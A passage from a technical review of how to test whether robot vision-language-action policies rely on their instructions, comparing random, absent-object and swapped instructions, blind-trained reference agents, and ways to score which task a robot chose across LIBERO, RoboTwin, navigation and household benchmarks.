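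| Benchmark | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8 / 99.0 / 66.4 | 97.7 / 96.6 / 53.2 | 98.2 / 73.6 / 37.4 | 98.5 / 90.4 / 75.2 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2 / 96.6 / 64.9 | 98.5 / 94.4 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 92.6 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 83.4 / 49.2 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0 / 81.5 / 11.7 | 97.5 / 75.2 / 4.0 | 97.0 / 49.0 / 4.8 | 97.2 / 61.4 / 12.0 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4 / 94.2 / 78.6 | 94.4 / 87.4 / 59.6 | 95.2 / 82.2 / 47.6 | 98.5 / 89.6 / 79.8 |
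| RoboTwin 2.0, clean | 72.8 / 60.3 / 48.9 | 69.5 / 58.2 / 48.4 | 91.9 / 81.6 / 51.0 | 92.9 / 82.6 / 59.6 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomized | 71.3 / 56.1 / 47.0 | 67.4 / 48.9 / 42.1 | 91.8 / 76.6 / 38.8 | 91.6 / 76.4 / 48.6 |

In LIBERO-Object, π0.5 kept 96.6% with random nouns in the instruction and fell to 64.9% with a random sentence. The drop with a random sentence does not show that π0.5 had been using the instruction to choose its target. Every instruction in this suite has the form "pick up the ... and place it in the basket", and only the object's name distinguishes one task from another, so an agent that chose its target from the instruction should have done about as badly with random nouns as with a random sentence.

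The random sentence also removed phrasing that appeared in every LIBERO-Object demonstration but did not identify the target. That change alone could account for the extra 32 points of failure. Unfamiliar text may disturb the agent's movements without affecting its choice of object, as an empty string seems to have done in Zhan and colleagues' experiments.

When the instruction named another visible object, the world-action models FastWAM and LingBot-VA both still went for the old target in over 96% of episodes. With a random sentence in LIBERO-Object, FastWAM kept 87.0% and LingBot-VA only 49.2%. That 38-point gap therefore doesn't measure a difference in how well the two models follow instructions.

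Jiang and colleagues also replayed one successful LIBERO-Object episode per model, changed the instruction at each recorded moment, and measured how far the predicted actions moved from those under the correct instruction. Random sentences generally moved the predictions most, a valid request for a different visible object moved them less, and a noun for something outside the scene moved them least. One episode per model is weak evidence, and the distances do not show where the arm would have gone, but they do show that text can change the predictions a lot without containing a usable request.

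The random-noun figure has a separate problem, because most of its instructions may still have named the target at least in part. The program replaced only words on a list of 45 object names. As published, the list includes "basket", "butter" and "sauce" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "dressing" or "juice". If the program used this published list, five of the ten LIBERO-Object instructions kept the target's full name and had only "basket" replaced. Three more kept part of the name, as in "tomato umbrella". Only the instructions for the butter and the cream cheese lost the target's name entirely.

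To average 96.6% overall, π0.5 must have succeeded in at least 83% of the episodes on those two tasks, even if it never failed on the other eight. This assumes every task had the same number of episodes. So it usually fetched the butter or the cream cheese when the instruction named something else. A replacement noun could also happen to name an object in the scene, because the list of 99 includes "milk" and nobody checked it against the scene.

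In LIBERO-Goal, the same substitution leaves much more of the request intact. The verbs and prepositions differ between tasks, and "stove" is missing from the list, so "turn on the stove" would stay unchanged. The 81.5% that π0.5 scored there with random nouns is therefore not evidence that it ignored language. Testers who use this substitution should read the resulting sentences to check whether they still identify the task.

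Random sentences need the same check. Of the ten templates Jiang and colleagues used, six produce statements, such as "The rusty lamp is resting next to the whale", and four produce requests, such as "Find the invisible trophy and bring it to the river". An agent should disregard a statement, but it should tell the user that it cannot find the trophy. A single score over both kinds therefore combines two different tests.

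### Objects that are not there

A request for an absent object is readable and may differ from a training instruction by one word. Unlike gibberish, it arises in ordinary use, such as when a user forgets that the orange juice is finished. Zhao and colleagues included such requests when they tested π0.5 in InstructMove. They ran 100 fixed scenes under each of five instructions. Each scene had one target and five objects of other categories. Reaching means the gripper came within a set distance of an object, and lifting means the robot grasped and raised it.

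| Instruction | What counted | Reached (%) | Lifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The named object | 74 | 48 |
| Alternative target | The newly named object | 72 | 53 |
| Generic ("object") | Any object | 100 | 66 |
| Empty | Any object | 100 | 64 |
| Absent object | Any object | 99 | 66 |

π0.5 reached for another object in 99 of 100 scenes when asked for one that was not there. It did the same when the instruction was empty, so the text does not seem to have affected whether it would grasp something. The lifting rates in the last three rows are not comparable with those in the first two, because they count any of the six objects and come from episodes that ran to the full time limit. An episode with a named target could end once the robot had lifted it.

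Counting a pick of any object shows whether the agent holds back, but not which object it prefers. π0.5 would score the same 100% under empty instructions whether it picked the original target in nearly every episode or in about one scene in six. The first pattern would mean that the scene alone was enough to identify the target, and the second that the agent was choosing without regard to the task.

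An agent told to act on an absent object should refuse or ask. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What?*, trained LLARVA, a VLA that generates its output as text, to do this by adding two kinds of impossible request to its training data. One kind names a plausible object that the scene lacks, such as "close the blue safe" when there is only a jar. The agent should reply that it sees no safe and ask whether the user means the jar. The other kind is absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the agent should refuse and stop.

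The agent was tested in 25 episodes of each of nine simulated tasks from RLBench, another manipulation benchmark. It detected every plausible false request and, on average over the nine tasks, 95.6% of the absurd ones. (The paper's text gives 97.8% for the absurd requests, but that is the average of the two kinds.) The original LLARVA detected none. Its training had not included any examples of refusing, so this result shows that an agent does not learn to refuse from ordinary demonstrations. It does not show whether LLARVA noticed that the safe was missing.

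An agent that refused everything would detect every impossible request, so a test of refusal also needs possible requests. Hsieh and colleagues therefore included some, and their agent completed 42.7% of them against 38.7% for LLARVA, a difference well within the margin of error. But they average the detection and execution rates into one overall score, which gave their agent 50% on the jar-closing task even though it never closed a jar. Testers should report the two rates separately.

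Their scoring rule for plausible requests gives credit when the agent correctly turns to the object that is really there. In a scene where only the jar can be closed, an agent that ignores its instructions would also turn to the jar, so only the spoken correction would distinguish it from an agent that understood the request. When a VLA cannot speak, the tester cannot tell whether it made a sensible guess about what the user meant or ignored the instruction.

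Some experimenters remove the named object from the scene instead of changing the instruction. When Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing away, the robot reached for the empty spot where it usually stood. When they put alphabet soup in its place, the robot picked up the soup. Because only the scene changed, these trials test whether the agent looks at the table before it acts. An agent that followed its instructions but had memorised where things stand would fail in the same way.

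### Requests that contradict themselves

A contradictory request, such as "pick up the ketchup without touching it", also calls for a refusal or a question, but it makes a poor control because it still contains the correct task. If the agent picks up the ketchup, it may have inferred the task from the scene or followed the first four words, and the score does not show which.

A low score is also hard to interpret, since extra clauses can disrupt an agent even when they contradict nothing. Zhan and colleagues reworded LIBERO-Goal instructions to mention irrelevant objects. In one example, they told the agent to put a wine bottle on the cabinet whether or not the drawers were open. π0.5 completed 68.6% of the tasks with these instructions, compared with 95.0% when the rewording used simple synonyms. Contradictory instructions are useful for studying whether an agent notices an impossible demand,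 but they should not be used as the baseline for a success rate.

### Another valid task in the same scene

A swapped instruction avoids most of these difficulties because it has one right answer, and its wording can be completely familiar to the agent. In LIBERO-Object, for example, "pick up the milk and place it in the basket" is the training instruction for one scene, and it can be given in another where the agent was trained to fetch the ketchup. Only the pairing of words and scene is new, so strange wording cannot be the reason if the agent still fetches the ketchup. If it fetches the milk, the instruction must have redirected it, unless it already favours the milk in that scene.

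When Zhao and colleagues used this substitute, naming another visible object, π0.5 reached that object in 72% of scenes, nearly the same as the 74% for the original target. Repeated runs of the benchmark differ by up to five points, so neither this gap nor the one in lifting is meaningful. The agent therefore used the instruction to decide what to grasp. It did not use it to decide whether to grasp, since it reached for something almost every time when the instruction was empty or named an absent object. Tested only under those two conditions, it would have seemed to ignore language.

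The wrong instruction still has to require the same skill as the original, or the test could confuse a failure of control with a failure to follow the request. Jiang and colleagues avoided this in LIBERO-Object by changing only the object to fetch and keeping the movement and the destination. The tester also needs to check that the new task does not complete the old one on the way. For example, "open the top drawer and put the bowl in it" is a poor replacement for "open the top drawer", because an agent that follows it perfectly will also satisfy the original conditions.

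The main control should therefore be a swapped instruction, taken word for word from the training instructions where possible, with several different swaps for each scene. An unreadable instruction is worth running as a second control because it shows the agent's default task and whether the agent acts when nobody has asked it to. Its form can change the score considerably (an empty string and "do something" scored 17 points apart in LIBERO-Spatial), so testers should run at least two forms and report them separately. They should also use the same time limit in every condition.

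If an agent completes the original task when given unreadable text, it did not need the instruction. The tester learns little from a failure until they check whether a swapped instruction can redirect the agent. LIBERO-Spatial offers no valid swap, so a low score under unreadable text there should not count as evidence that the agent follows instructions.

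## Agents trained without instructions as a second reference

An agent trained with instructions may fail without one only because it is not used to the missing text. To rule this out, the tester can train another agent that never receives an instruction. Any failures by that agent cannot be due to unfamiliar input of this kind.

### Removing the instruction before training

The tester trains a new agent with the same network design and demonstrations as the agent under test, but blanks the instruction in every training example, and then tests the new agent without instructions. If the two agents have about the same motor skill, the new agent's success rate estimates the blind floor, which is how much of the benchmark an agent can solve without instructions. Removing the instruction only at test time from an agent trained with instructions shows what that particular agent does without it.

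An agent given an empty instruction can score very differently from one trained without instructions. Suppose an agent follows every instruction and waits when it receives none. In the test kitchen, where the only task is to put the bowl on the plate, it scores 0% with an empty instruction. An agent trained in the same kitchen without instructions would learn to put the bowl on the plate and score about 95%. The first agent depends on its instruction even though an agent can do well on the test without one.

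LIBERO-Long provides a real example. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that OpenVLA-OFT's success in this suite dropped significantly when the instruction was blank at test time, and attributes the drop to a greater need for guidance in long tasks. But Lian and colleagues trained an agent without any instructions, and it completed 86.0% of the same suite. Most of LIBERO-Long therefore doesn't require an instruction. OpenVLA-OFT may have come to rely on the text anyway, or the blank input may have disturbed its movements. (*LIBERO-Plus* found a significant drop only in LIBERO-Long, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 13% that Xie and Alanwar measured for OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-Goal.)

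A finished agent that receives an empty instruction in every episode is instruction-blind, so at least one blind agent can reach its score. If an agent of the same design retrained without instructions scores lower, its training probably went badly, and the tester should use the higher score to estimate the blind floor.

### Origins in navigation

The method comes from research on agents that move through simulated buildings. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) used published code to retrain agents on three benchmarks with some of their inputs replaced by zeros. The network kept the same number of parameters, and every version still received its previous action and a list of the moves currently possible.

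In Matterport Room-to-Room, the agent follows a written route through scans of real homes. In THOR-Nav, it must approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave in a simulated room. In embodied question answering (EQA), it must find the object that a question is about and then answer the question. The table gives success rates for the first two benchmarks and the remaining distance to the object for EQA, where lower is better. "New" means the building did not appear in training.

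| Agent | Matterport, familiar (%) | Matterport, new (%) | THOR-Nav, familiar (%) | THOR-Nav, new (%) | EQA, new (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 27.1 | 19.6 | 77.7 | 18.1 | 4.17 |
| No instruction | 21.2 | 16.6 | 35.6 | 7.5 | 4.11 |
| No vision | 23.0 | 22.1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.64 |
| Neither | 18.5 | 17.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.53 |
| Simple baseline | 15.9 | 16.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 4.21 |

The simple baseline walks in a random direction in Matterport and takes 100 random actions in THOR-Nav. In EQA, it is a trained agent with a simpler controller.

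Some agents with a missing input beat the full model. In new Matterport homes, the agent without vision did best, so that result concerns the camera images and not the instructions. In EQA, the agent that never received the question stopped 4.11 metres from the object, and the full model stopped 4.17 metres away. The six-centimetre difference is trivial, but the full model should have stopped much closer than the other agent if the question had helped it find the object. Thomason and colleagues also varied the agents' starting distance from the object, and concluded that the full model did not seem to use the question in any version of the task.

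A separate test of the answers showed the models the last images along the correct route. A model that saw the images but not the question answered correctly 44.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for the full model and 19.8% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer. It had learned which answers were likely in a room with certain colours and features. On IQUAD V1, another question-answering benchmark, the same test gave 43.5% without the question, 88.3% for the full model and 41.7% for the most common answers. IQUAD V1 randomises its scenes to prevent this kind of guessing, which evidently worked.

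The reference score from agents trained without instructions also depends on the training method. The table's Matterport results come from teacher forcing, in which the agent moves along the correct route during training, whatever action it predicted. With student forcing, the agent follows its own predictions and learns to correct them. Switching to student forcing raised the full model's score in new homes to 21.8% and lowered the score of the agent without instructions to 13.3%, so the gap grew from 3.0 to 8.5 points.

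### Why random actions are too weak a reference

An agent that acts at random has neither instructions nor skill. It bumps into walls, turns back and stops in the wrong place, so a trained agent can beat it just by having learned to move sensibly. In familiar THOR-Nav rooms, the full model beat the random agent by more than 75 points, and an agent trained without instructions beat the random agent by 33.

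Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, found an even larger discrepancy when they moved the Room-to-Room routes into continuous 3D space, creating a benchmark called VLN-CE. Agents in the original benchmark jump between fixed viewpoints, usually four to six times per route. In VLN-CE, a route takes about 56 small movements, and the agent can get stuck on furniture. In new buildings, an agent that took random actions succeeded in about 3% of episodes, as did one that picked a random heading and walked straight ahead. The trained model reached 20%, and the same model trained without instructions reached 17%. The full model therefore beat random actions by 17 points but beat the model trained without instructions by only 3.

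Krantz and colleagues later raised success in new buildings to 32% with a better network and more elaborate training. Subtracting the earlier 17% from this figure would be wrong, because a blind agent might also have benefited from that training. The reference agent therefore has to be retrained whenever the method changes.

Hand-written rules are no more dependable. Thomason and colleagues found that walking in a random direction succeeded in 16.3% of new Room-to-Room episodes. Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Room-Across-Room*, ran a similar rule on Room-to-Room and it succeeded only 8.2% of the time, perhaps because the earlier rule turned right whenever the way ahead was blocked. Such a detail should not determine how well a language model appears to follow directions.

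Thomason, Murray and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation*, using a search task. Two people had exchanged typed questions and answers while one of them looked for a room containing a certain object. The agent received their conversation and was scored on how many metres closer it got to the goal. In familiar houses, random movement gained 0.42 metres, an agent trained without any text 5.72 and the full model 5.92. The difference between the two trained agents was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the agent without text had memorised the houses. In new houses, the agent without text gained 1.74 metres and the full model 2.35, a significant difference. A tester who compared the full model only with random movement would have thought it most successful in the familiar houses, where the conversation helped it least.

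### When the full model also fails

A near-zero score from an agent trained without instructions is informative only if the full model does clearly better. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. In new rooms, the agent trained without language completed 0.2% of the test tasks and the full model completed 0.5%. Both agents completed so few tasks that the comparison could not show whether the instructions mattered.

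Shorter tasks were more informative. Shridhar and colleagues moved the agent along a recorded demonstration to the start of each step and had it carry out only that step. They reduced the credit for success when the agent took longer than the demonstration. In familiar rooms, the agent without language averaged 59%, compared with 67% for the full model. In new rooms, it averaged 30%, compared with 45%.

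The difference between the agent without language and the full model varied greatly by step. In familiar rooms, they scored 87% and 85% on heating an object, but 28% and 49% on walking to the next location. An agent standing at a microwave with a potato in its hand can easily guess what comes next, but it can't tell from a view of the kitchen where the user wants it to go.

Ku and colleagues used the earlier findings to design Room-Across-Room, a benchmark meant to be harder to solve without language. Room-to-Room routes always take the shortest way to the goal and vary little in length, so an agent can learn to walk a typical distance and stop. In Room-Across-Room, the lengths vary much more and 44.5% of the routes are not the shortest. An agent trained and tested without instructions succeeded in 7.8% of episodes in new buildings, slightly less often than a random walk at 8.8%. The full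 model reached 22 to 23%, depending on the language of the instructions. An agent with instructions but no vision reached 16 to 18%, which shows that phrases such as "turn left" are useful by themselves.

### Three experiments with robot arms

Lian and colleagues applied the method to a VLA built from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL and a GR00T-style action module. They trained it three times with the instruction masked, each time on different data.

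The first data set came from RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot moves objects between containers and surfaces. Over 24 tasks, the agent without instructions averaged 44.6% and the full model 47.8%. With 50 episodes per task, chance could produce a gap of that size. Two other VLAs built on Qwen3-VL scored 39.0% and 43.9% with their instructions, so the agent without instructions would rank above both on this benchmark.

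In the second experiment, the agent trained on all four LIBERO suites together and then attempted 500 episodes in each. The last column shows Xie and Alanwar's results for a single OpenVLA-OFT agent, also trained on all four suites, when it received unreadable text at test time.

| Suite | Full model (%) | Trained without instructions (%) | Difference (points) | OpenVLA-OFT, unreadable text (%) |
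|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 7.6 | 82–86 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | −0.8 | 100 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 6.0 | – |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 87.6 | 10 |

The agent trained without instructions did well wherever the scene identifies the task and failed in LIBERO-Goal, as the information bound predicts. Training without instructions and removing them only at test time agree closely here, although the models differ. The two methods do not always agree, since π0.5 failed in a large share of LIBERO-Object episodes when its instruction was empty.

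The average over the four suites doesn't show most of this. The agent without instructions averaged 71.4%, not far below the 76.5% that Lian and colleagues list for OpenVLA, a well-known earlier VLA. It beat OpenVLA in three suites, by more than 30 points in LIBERO-Long, and its average was lower only because of LIBERO-Goal.

For the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained agents on BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of demonstrations by real robots in varied scenes. They tested the agents in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training images. The full model had an average success rate of 55.2% on four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. The agent trained without instructions succeeded in almost none of its episodes, although its prediction error in training was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the full model.

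Lian and colleagues call these errors comparable and conclude that the agent had found visual shortcuts even in varied data. But the error without instructions is about 60% higher, so the instruction did help. A low training error is also weak evidence that an agent could choose the task by itself. The error comes from recorded images, and in many of them the operator's arm is already moving toward the target. The agent can then predict the next movement by continuing the current one, but when it acts alone, it has to make the first move.

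### Why failure in new scenes proves little about the full model

In SimplerEnv, the full model succeeded in more than half of its episodes and the agent trained without instructions in almost none. This gap does not prove that the full model uses language, because the near-zero score could mean either that the agent without instructions attempted the wrong tasks or that it lacked the competence to complete the right ones.

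Training with instructions could have improved the full model's skill without making it depend on instructions later. If demonstrations in similar scenes show different tasks, the instruction indicates which movement to expect, which may help the network learn each movement properly. At test time, seeing a carrot next to a plate might then be enough for it to choose the right movement. A network trained without instructions has to learn conflicting movements from the same images, and it may drift between them when it acts. Lian and colleagues suggest another reason for the blind agent's failure, which is that it had relied on lighting or background features that were missing in the simulator. Both explanations concern the blind agent, so we can't infer from them whether the full model would put the carrot somewhere else if the user asked.

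To find out, a tester would have to give the full model a swapped instruction in the same SimplerEnv scenes. The problem is much smaller in LIBERO, because the agent trained without instructions could control the arm in the other three suites. Its 9.8% in LIBERO-Goal is therefore much more likely to result from the missing instruction than from poor control of the arm.

### Costs and limits

Training a reference agent without instructions requires a second training run and the original data and code, whereas testing a finished agent with an empty instruction requires only additional episodes. Lian and colleagues trained their SimplerEnv models for 50,000 steps on eight GPUs, and a counterpart trained without instructions needs a similar run for every design and data set. Researchers sometimes have another use for such a model, which makes the extra training easier to justify. *Seeing Is Not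 Reaching* (2026) includes a method that runs π0.5 together with a separately trained vision-action version to strengthen the influence of the instruction.

Retraining also produces a different network, with its own strengths and weaknesses. The agent trained without instructions beat the full model in ten of the 24 RoboCasa tasks, although an ideal agent would never do worse with an instruction than without one, since it could ignore the text. In one of these tasks, it put a bottle in a cabinet in 70% of episodes, against 46% for the full model. Some of these differences are chance, and some probably come from differences between the training runs, because Lian and colleagues took the full model's results from the developers of the training framework. To interpret a difference of a few points, a tester should train both agents in the same way, each with several random seeds.

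A high blind score describes the benchmark, not the agent under test. The 99.6% in LIBERO-Object means that an agent doesn't need an instruction to succeed there. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 respond differently to a swapped instruction in that suite, and only testing the agents themselves could have revealed this difference.

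## Scoring what the agent does under a wrong instruction

An episode with a swapped instruction has two tasks worth scoring: the one the new instruction requests, and the scene's own task, which the original instruction named. Reporting only one of these scores can mislead. In LIBERO-Object, π0.5 completed 98.2% of the tasks with the correct instruction. When Jiang and colleagues asked for another visible object instead, it completed the scene's own task in 69.5% of episodes, the requested task in 11.5%, and neither in the remaining 19%. A reader who saw only the 98.2% and 69.5% figures might think that π0.5 had obeyed the new instruction in more than a quarter of the episodes.

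The 11.5% score on the requested task does not by itself show whether π0.5 usually went for the wrong object or went for the right one and dropped it.

### Four outcomes

In a swapped episode, the agent can complete the requested task, the scene's own task, another task that the scene allows, or no task. Completing the requested task suggests that the agent followed the instruction, and completing the scene's own task suggests that it did not.

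An agent that completes some other task may have a default that differs from the scene's own task, or may have followed only part of the instruction. The tester should therefore record which other task the agent completed. Li and colleagues saw partial matches in a MANIPSCOPE scene where the instruction names an object by colour and category. In 14 of 35 episodes, the first object the robot touched had only one of the two requested properties. For example, one robot that should have raised a brown coffee box first touched a brown soap.

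A simulator normally checks only the scene's own goal and stops when the agent meets it. For the control, the tester writes a goal predicate for every task the scene allows, turns off the early stop, and checks all the predicates at the end of each episode. If none is true, the agent completed nothing. The program should also log when each predicate first becomes true, because an agent may complete a task and then undo it, for example by lifting the bowl off the plate again.

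The table shows the resulting scores for three imaginary agents in the test kitchen, whose own task is to put the bowl on the plate. Each agent receives each of three instructions 100 times. The follower and the default agent complete 95% of the tasks they attempt. The clumsy follower always attempts the requested task but completes it only 40% of the time.

| Agent | Instruction | Bowl on plate | Bowl on stove | Cabinet open | Nothing |
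|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | Bowl on plate | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Follower | Bowl on stove | 0 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Follower | Open cabinet | 0 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| Default agent | Bowl on plate | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Default agent | Bowl on stove | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Default agent | Open cabinet | 95 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Clumsy follower | Bowl on plate | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Clumsy follower | Bowl on stove | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
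| Clumsy follower | Open cabinet | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The completions of both followers lie on the diagonal, while those of the default agent fill a single column. Either score alone would hide this difference. Averaged over the three instructions, the clumsy follower completes the requested task 40% of the time and the default agent 32%, although the follower tries to obey every instruction and the default agent ignores them all. If the tester gave only the two wrong instructions and counted bowls on the plate, both followers would score zero, as would a robot that never moved.

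Real agents can produce the same patterns. Li and colleagues asked π0.5 and Motus, a world-action model, to pick up a red or a blue block from a table that also held a green one. They used the same 20 starting scenes for both requests and recorded which block the gripper touched first. When asked for the red block, Motus touched red in 13 episodes, blue in one and green in six. Its counts were the same when asked for the blue block. π0.5 touched red in 18 episodes and green in two when asked for red, and blue in 17 and red in three when asked for blue. Motus completed 13 of the 20 requests for the red block, which would look like moderate instruction following without the results for the blue block.

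### What the agent chose and what it finished

Because goal predicates register only completed tasks, the tester has to measure the agent's choice separately.

Fang and colleagues did this with π0.5 on a real robot arm. For most scenes, they trained it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others, then tested each instruction ten times. The robot succeeded twice when the instruction named a can of Pringles and three times when it named the rightmost of three identical cups. These scores are similar, but the robot went for the Pringles in eight of the ten episodes and failed to pick them up in six of those. It went for the right-hand cup only three times, and in the other seven episodes it picked up the middle cup, as in its main training task. The Pringles result is mainly a failure of control, and the cup result is a failure to follow the instruction.

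Researchers have used several signs of choice, and each makes its own errors.

| Measure | What counts as choosing an object | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contact (LIBERO-CF) | The gripper touches it at some point | Counts accidental touches; can credit two objects in one episode |
| Committed approach (Jiang and colleagues' "Tend") | The robot makes a committed approach or tries to handle it | Depends on what the judge considers committed |
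| First contact (MANIPSCOPE) | It is the first object touched with a force of at least 0.1 newtons | Counts a brush on the way to another object |
| Displacement (MANIPSCOPE) | It is the first candidate to move at least 5 cm | Counts pushes; misses early failures and tasks that move no candidate |

A committed approach is the only one of these signs that does not require the robot to reach the object, so it can show a choice even when the grasp misses. But it is defined in words, and two people may disagree about when an approach becomes committed. The other measures use fixed rules that a program can apply to every episode.

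Li and colleagues applied both of their measures to the same 315 episodes, from five robot policies and two tool-using language models. In 21 episodes, the agent first touched a wrong object but still succeeded. In 15 of those, the wrong object moved less than 5 cm, so the agent had probably just brushed it. Changing the force threshold does not remove the problem. In one successful episode, the gripper touched the wrong bottle with 0.3 newtons of force before gripping the right one, so a threshold of 1 newton would have avoided that error. But moving from 0.1 to 1 newton raised or lowered each agent's number of correct choices by up to three in 35.

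The displacement rule ignores light touches but also misses some choices. On the six tasks that require picking something up, it recorded no choice in 15 of 210 episodes, compared with four for the first-contact rule. It also fails when the task does not involve moving a candidate. When the task was to hit a block with a hammer or press a bell, no candidate moved 5 cm in 104 of 105 episodes.

First contact also failed to show the agent's choice on the bell task, because the simulator counts a press when the gripper comes close enough, even if it doesn't touch the bell. The agents succeeded in 26 of 35 episodes, but the program never recorded a contact with the bell. Since an episode without a contact counts as an incorrect choice, this task reduced the agents' score for choosing the right category of object from 80% to 53%. For such tasks, the tester needs another way to tell which object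 the agent chose, such as how close the gripper comes to each button or bell.

A grasp is better evidence than a touch of which object a policy selected. Li and colleagues reran ten policies for 2,400 episodes and logged the state of the gripper. They counted a grasp when both fingers touched an object, had closed by at least a tenth of their range, and kept hold for at least three consecutive readings while the object moved 2 cm or more with the gripper. The policies grasped a wrong object in 83% of the failed episodes and 6% of the successful ones. They touched a wrong object in 41% of the successful episodes, so touch alone is a poor indicator of selection. This strict definition of a grasp probably misses some wrong choices.

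The order in which objects move also matters. The logs from the main MANIPSCOPE evaluation recorded the greatest distance each object moved but not which moved first. In 46% of the failures on eleven selection scenes, both the target and a wrong object moved at least 5 cm, so the logs could not show which one the robot chose first.

None of these measures shows which task the agent is attempting when two tasks use the same object. An agent that picks up the bowl may be about to put it on the plate or on the stove, so the tester also has to record where it carries the bowl.

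### Faithful and biased scores in LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built the LIBERO-CF benchmark to score swapped episodes against both targets. It assigns 50 new tasks to LIBERO layouts, and each agent attempts every task 50 times. The tasks form four suites. The targets in CF-Spatial are objects that were only background during training, and those in CF-Object are different objects from the usual targets. CF-Long has new targets in longer tasks, and CF-OOD has target objects that the agents never saw in their LIBERO training.

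The table gives the faithful score, which is for the requested task, followed by the biased score, which is for the scene's own task. Both are percentages.

| Suite | Tasks | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial, success | 15 | 1.1 / 80.7 | 34.4 / 19.1 | 24.4 / 56.9 |
| CF-Object, success | 10 | 0.0 / 97.6 | 0.0 / 45.0 | 5.8 / 66.8 |
| CF-Long, success | 10 | 0.2 / 54.4 | 1.1 / 63.1 | 15.8 / 50.4 |
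| CF-OOD, success | 15 | 0.1 / 81.7 | 2.7 / 52.9 | 6.9 / 69.6 |
| Average success | 50 | 0.4 / 78.6 | 9.6 / 45.0 | 13.2 / 60.9 |
| Average contact | 50 | 4.7 / 83.6 | 28.8 / 63.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 |

On average, all three agents completed the old task far more often than the requested one, but the two scores rank them differently. π0, an earlier version of π0.5, has the lowest biased success, so it would seem the most obedient judged by that score alone, but π0.5 completed more of the requested tasks. π0's biased success is low mainly because it completed neither task in about 45% of episodes, compared with about 26% for π0.5.

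In CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of episodes and the training object in 37.1%. These add up to 108%, so it touched both in at least 8% of episodes. It touched the requested object more often in this suite. Its success rate of 34.4% would not have shown this.

A lower biased score can also make a remedy look better than it is. Fang and colleagues tried to strengthen the instruction's influence by computing each action with and without it and enlarging the difference, much as Zhan and colleagues did. With this change, π0's biased success in CF-Object fell from 45.0 to 15.0%, but its faithful success rose only from 0.0 to 0.6%. It still touched the old object in 50.6% of episodes, down from 59.4%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from π0 failing at the old task more often rather than completing the new one. The same method did help π0.5 in that suite, raising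 its faithful success from 5.8 to 9.2%.

To test whether the low faithful scores came from a lack of skill at the new tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions. Average success doubled from 20.0 to 40.0%, and contact with the requested object rose from 39.0 to 64.4%. π0.5's success rose from 24.4 to 54.4%, so it could do many tasks it had failed while the training object was on the table.

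Removing an object also leaves fewer things to grasp, so an agent that ignored the instruction would choose the requested object more often by chance, which may explain part of the improvement. Even after its usual target was removed, OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in only 31.9% of episodes, so that target was not the only obstacle.

### Replacing the target in simulation and on real robots

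In their LIBERO-Object swaps, Jiang and colleagues asked for each of the other five objects in the scene in turn. They also tested two of the agents in six real scenes with several visible objects within reach. The table shows how often the robot approached each target and how often it completed the corresponding task, in percent.

| Setting | Agent | Approached: requested | Approached: original | Completed: requested | Completed: original |
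|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

The approach figures explain the 19% of episodes in which π0.5 completed neither task in LIBERO-Object. It approached one of the two objects in almost every episode, and in 17% of all episodes it approached the old object but failed to finish the task. The new instruction therefore disrupted its movements more often than it redirected them. When π0.5 did approach the requested object, it completed the task about 88% of the time, so it had the skill for at least some of the swaps.

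The real robots also tended to approach the original target, so a peculiarity of the simulator is an unlikely explanation. When π0.5 approached the requested object on the real robot, it completed the task only about half the time, compared with about nine times in ten for the original object. Some of its failures on the real robot were therefore failures of control, but these cannot account for the 80.8% of episodes in which it approached the original object.

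In LIBERO-Object scenes, π0.5 often fails to follow a swapped instruction, but its measured success rate varies between studies. It completed the requested task in 5.8% of episodes in LIBERO-CF, 11.5% in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, and 28% in those of Xie and Alanwar. The choice of swaps may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues found that two LIBERO agents almost always followed a new instruction when it switched between objects in the two positions where training targets had stood, and rarely otherwise. An average over swaps can therefore depend on how many of the named objects are in a familiar position, so testers should publish the results for each swap.

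### Completions that happen by accident

A goal predicate checks where things are, so it can be true without the agent having attempted the task. The simplest case is a goal that is true at the start. If the cabinet is already closed, even an agent that never moves completes "close the cabinet".

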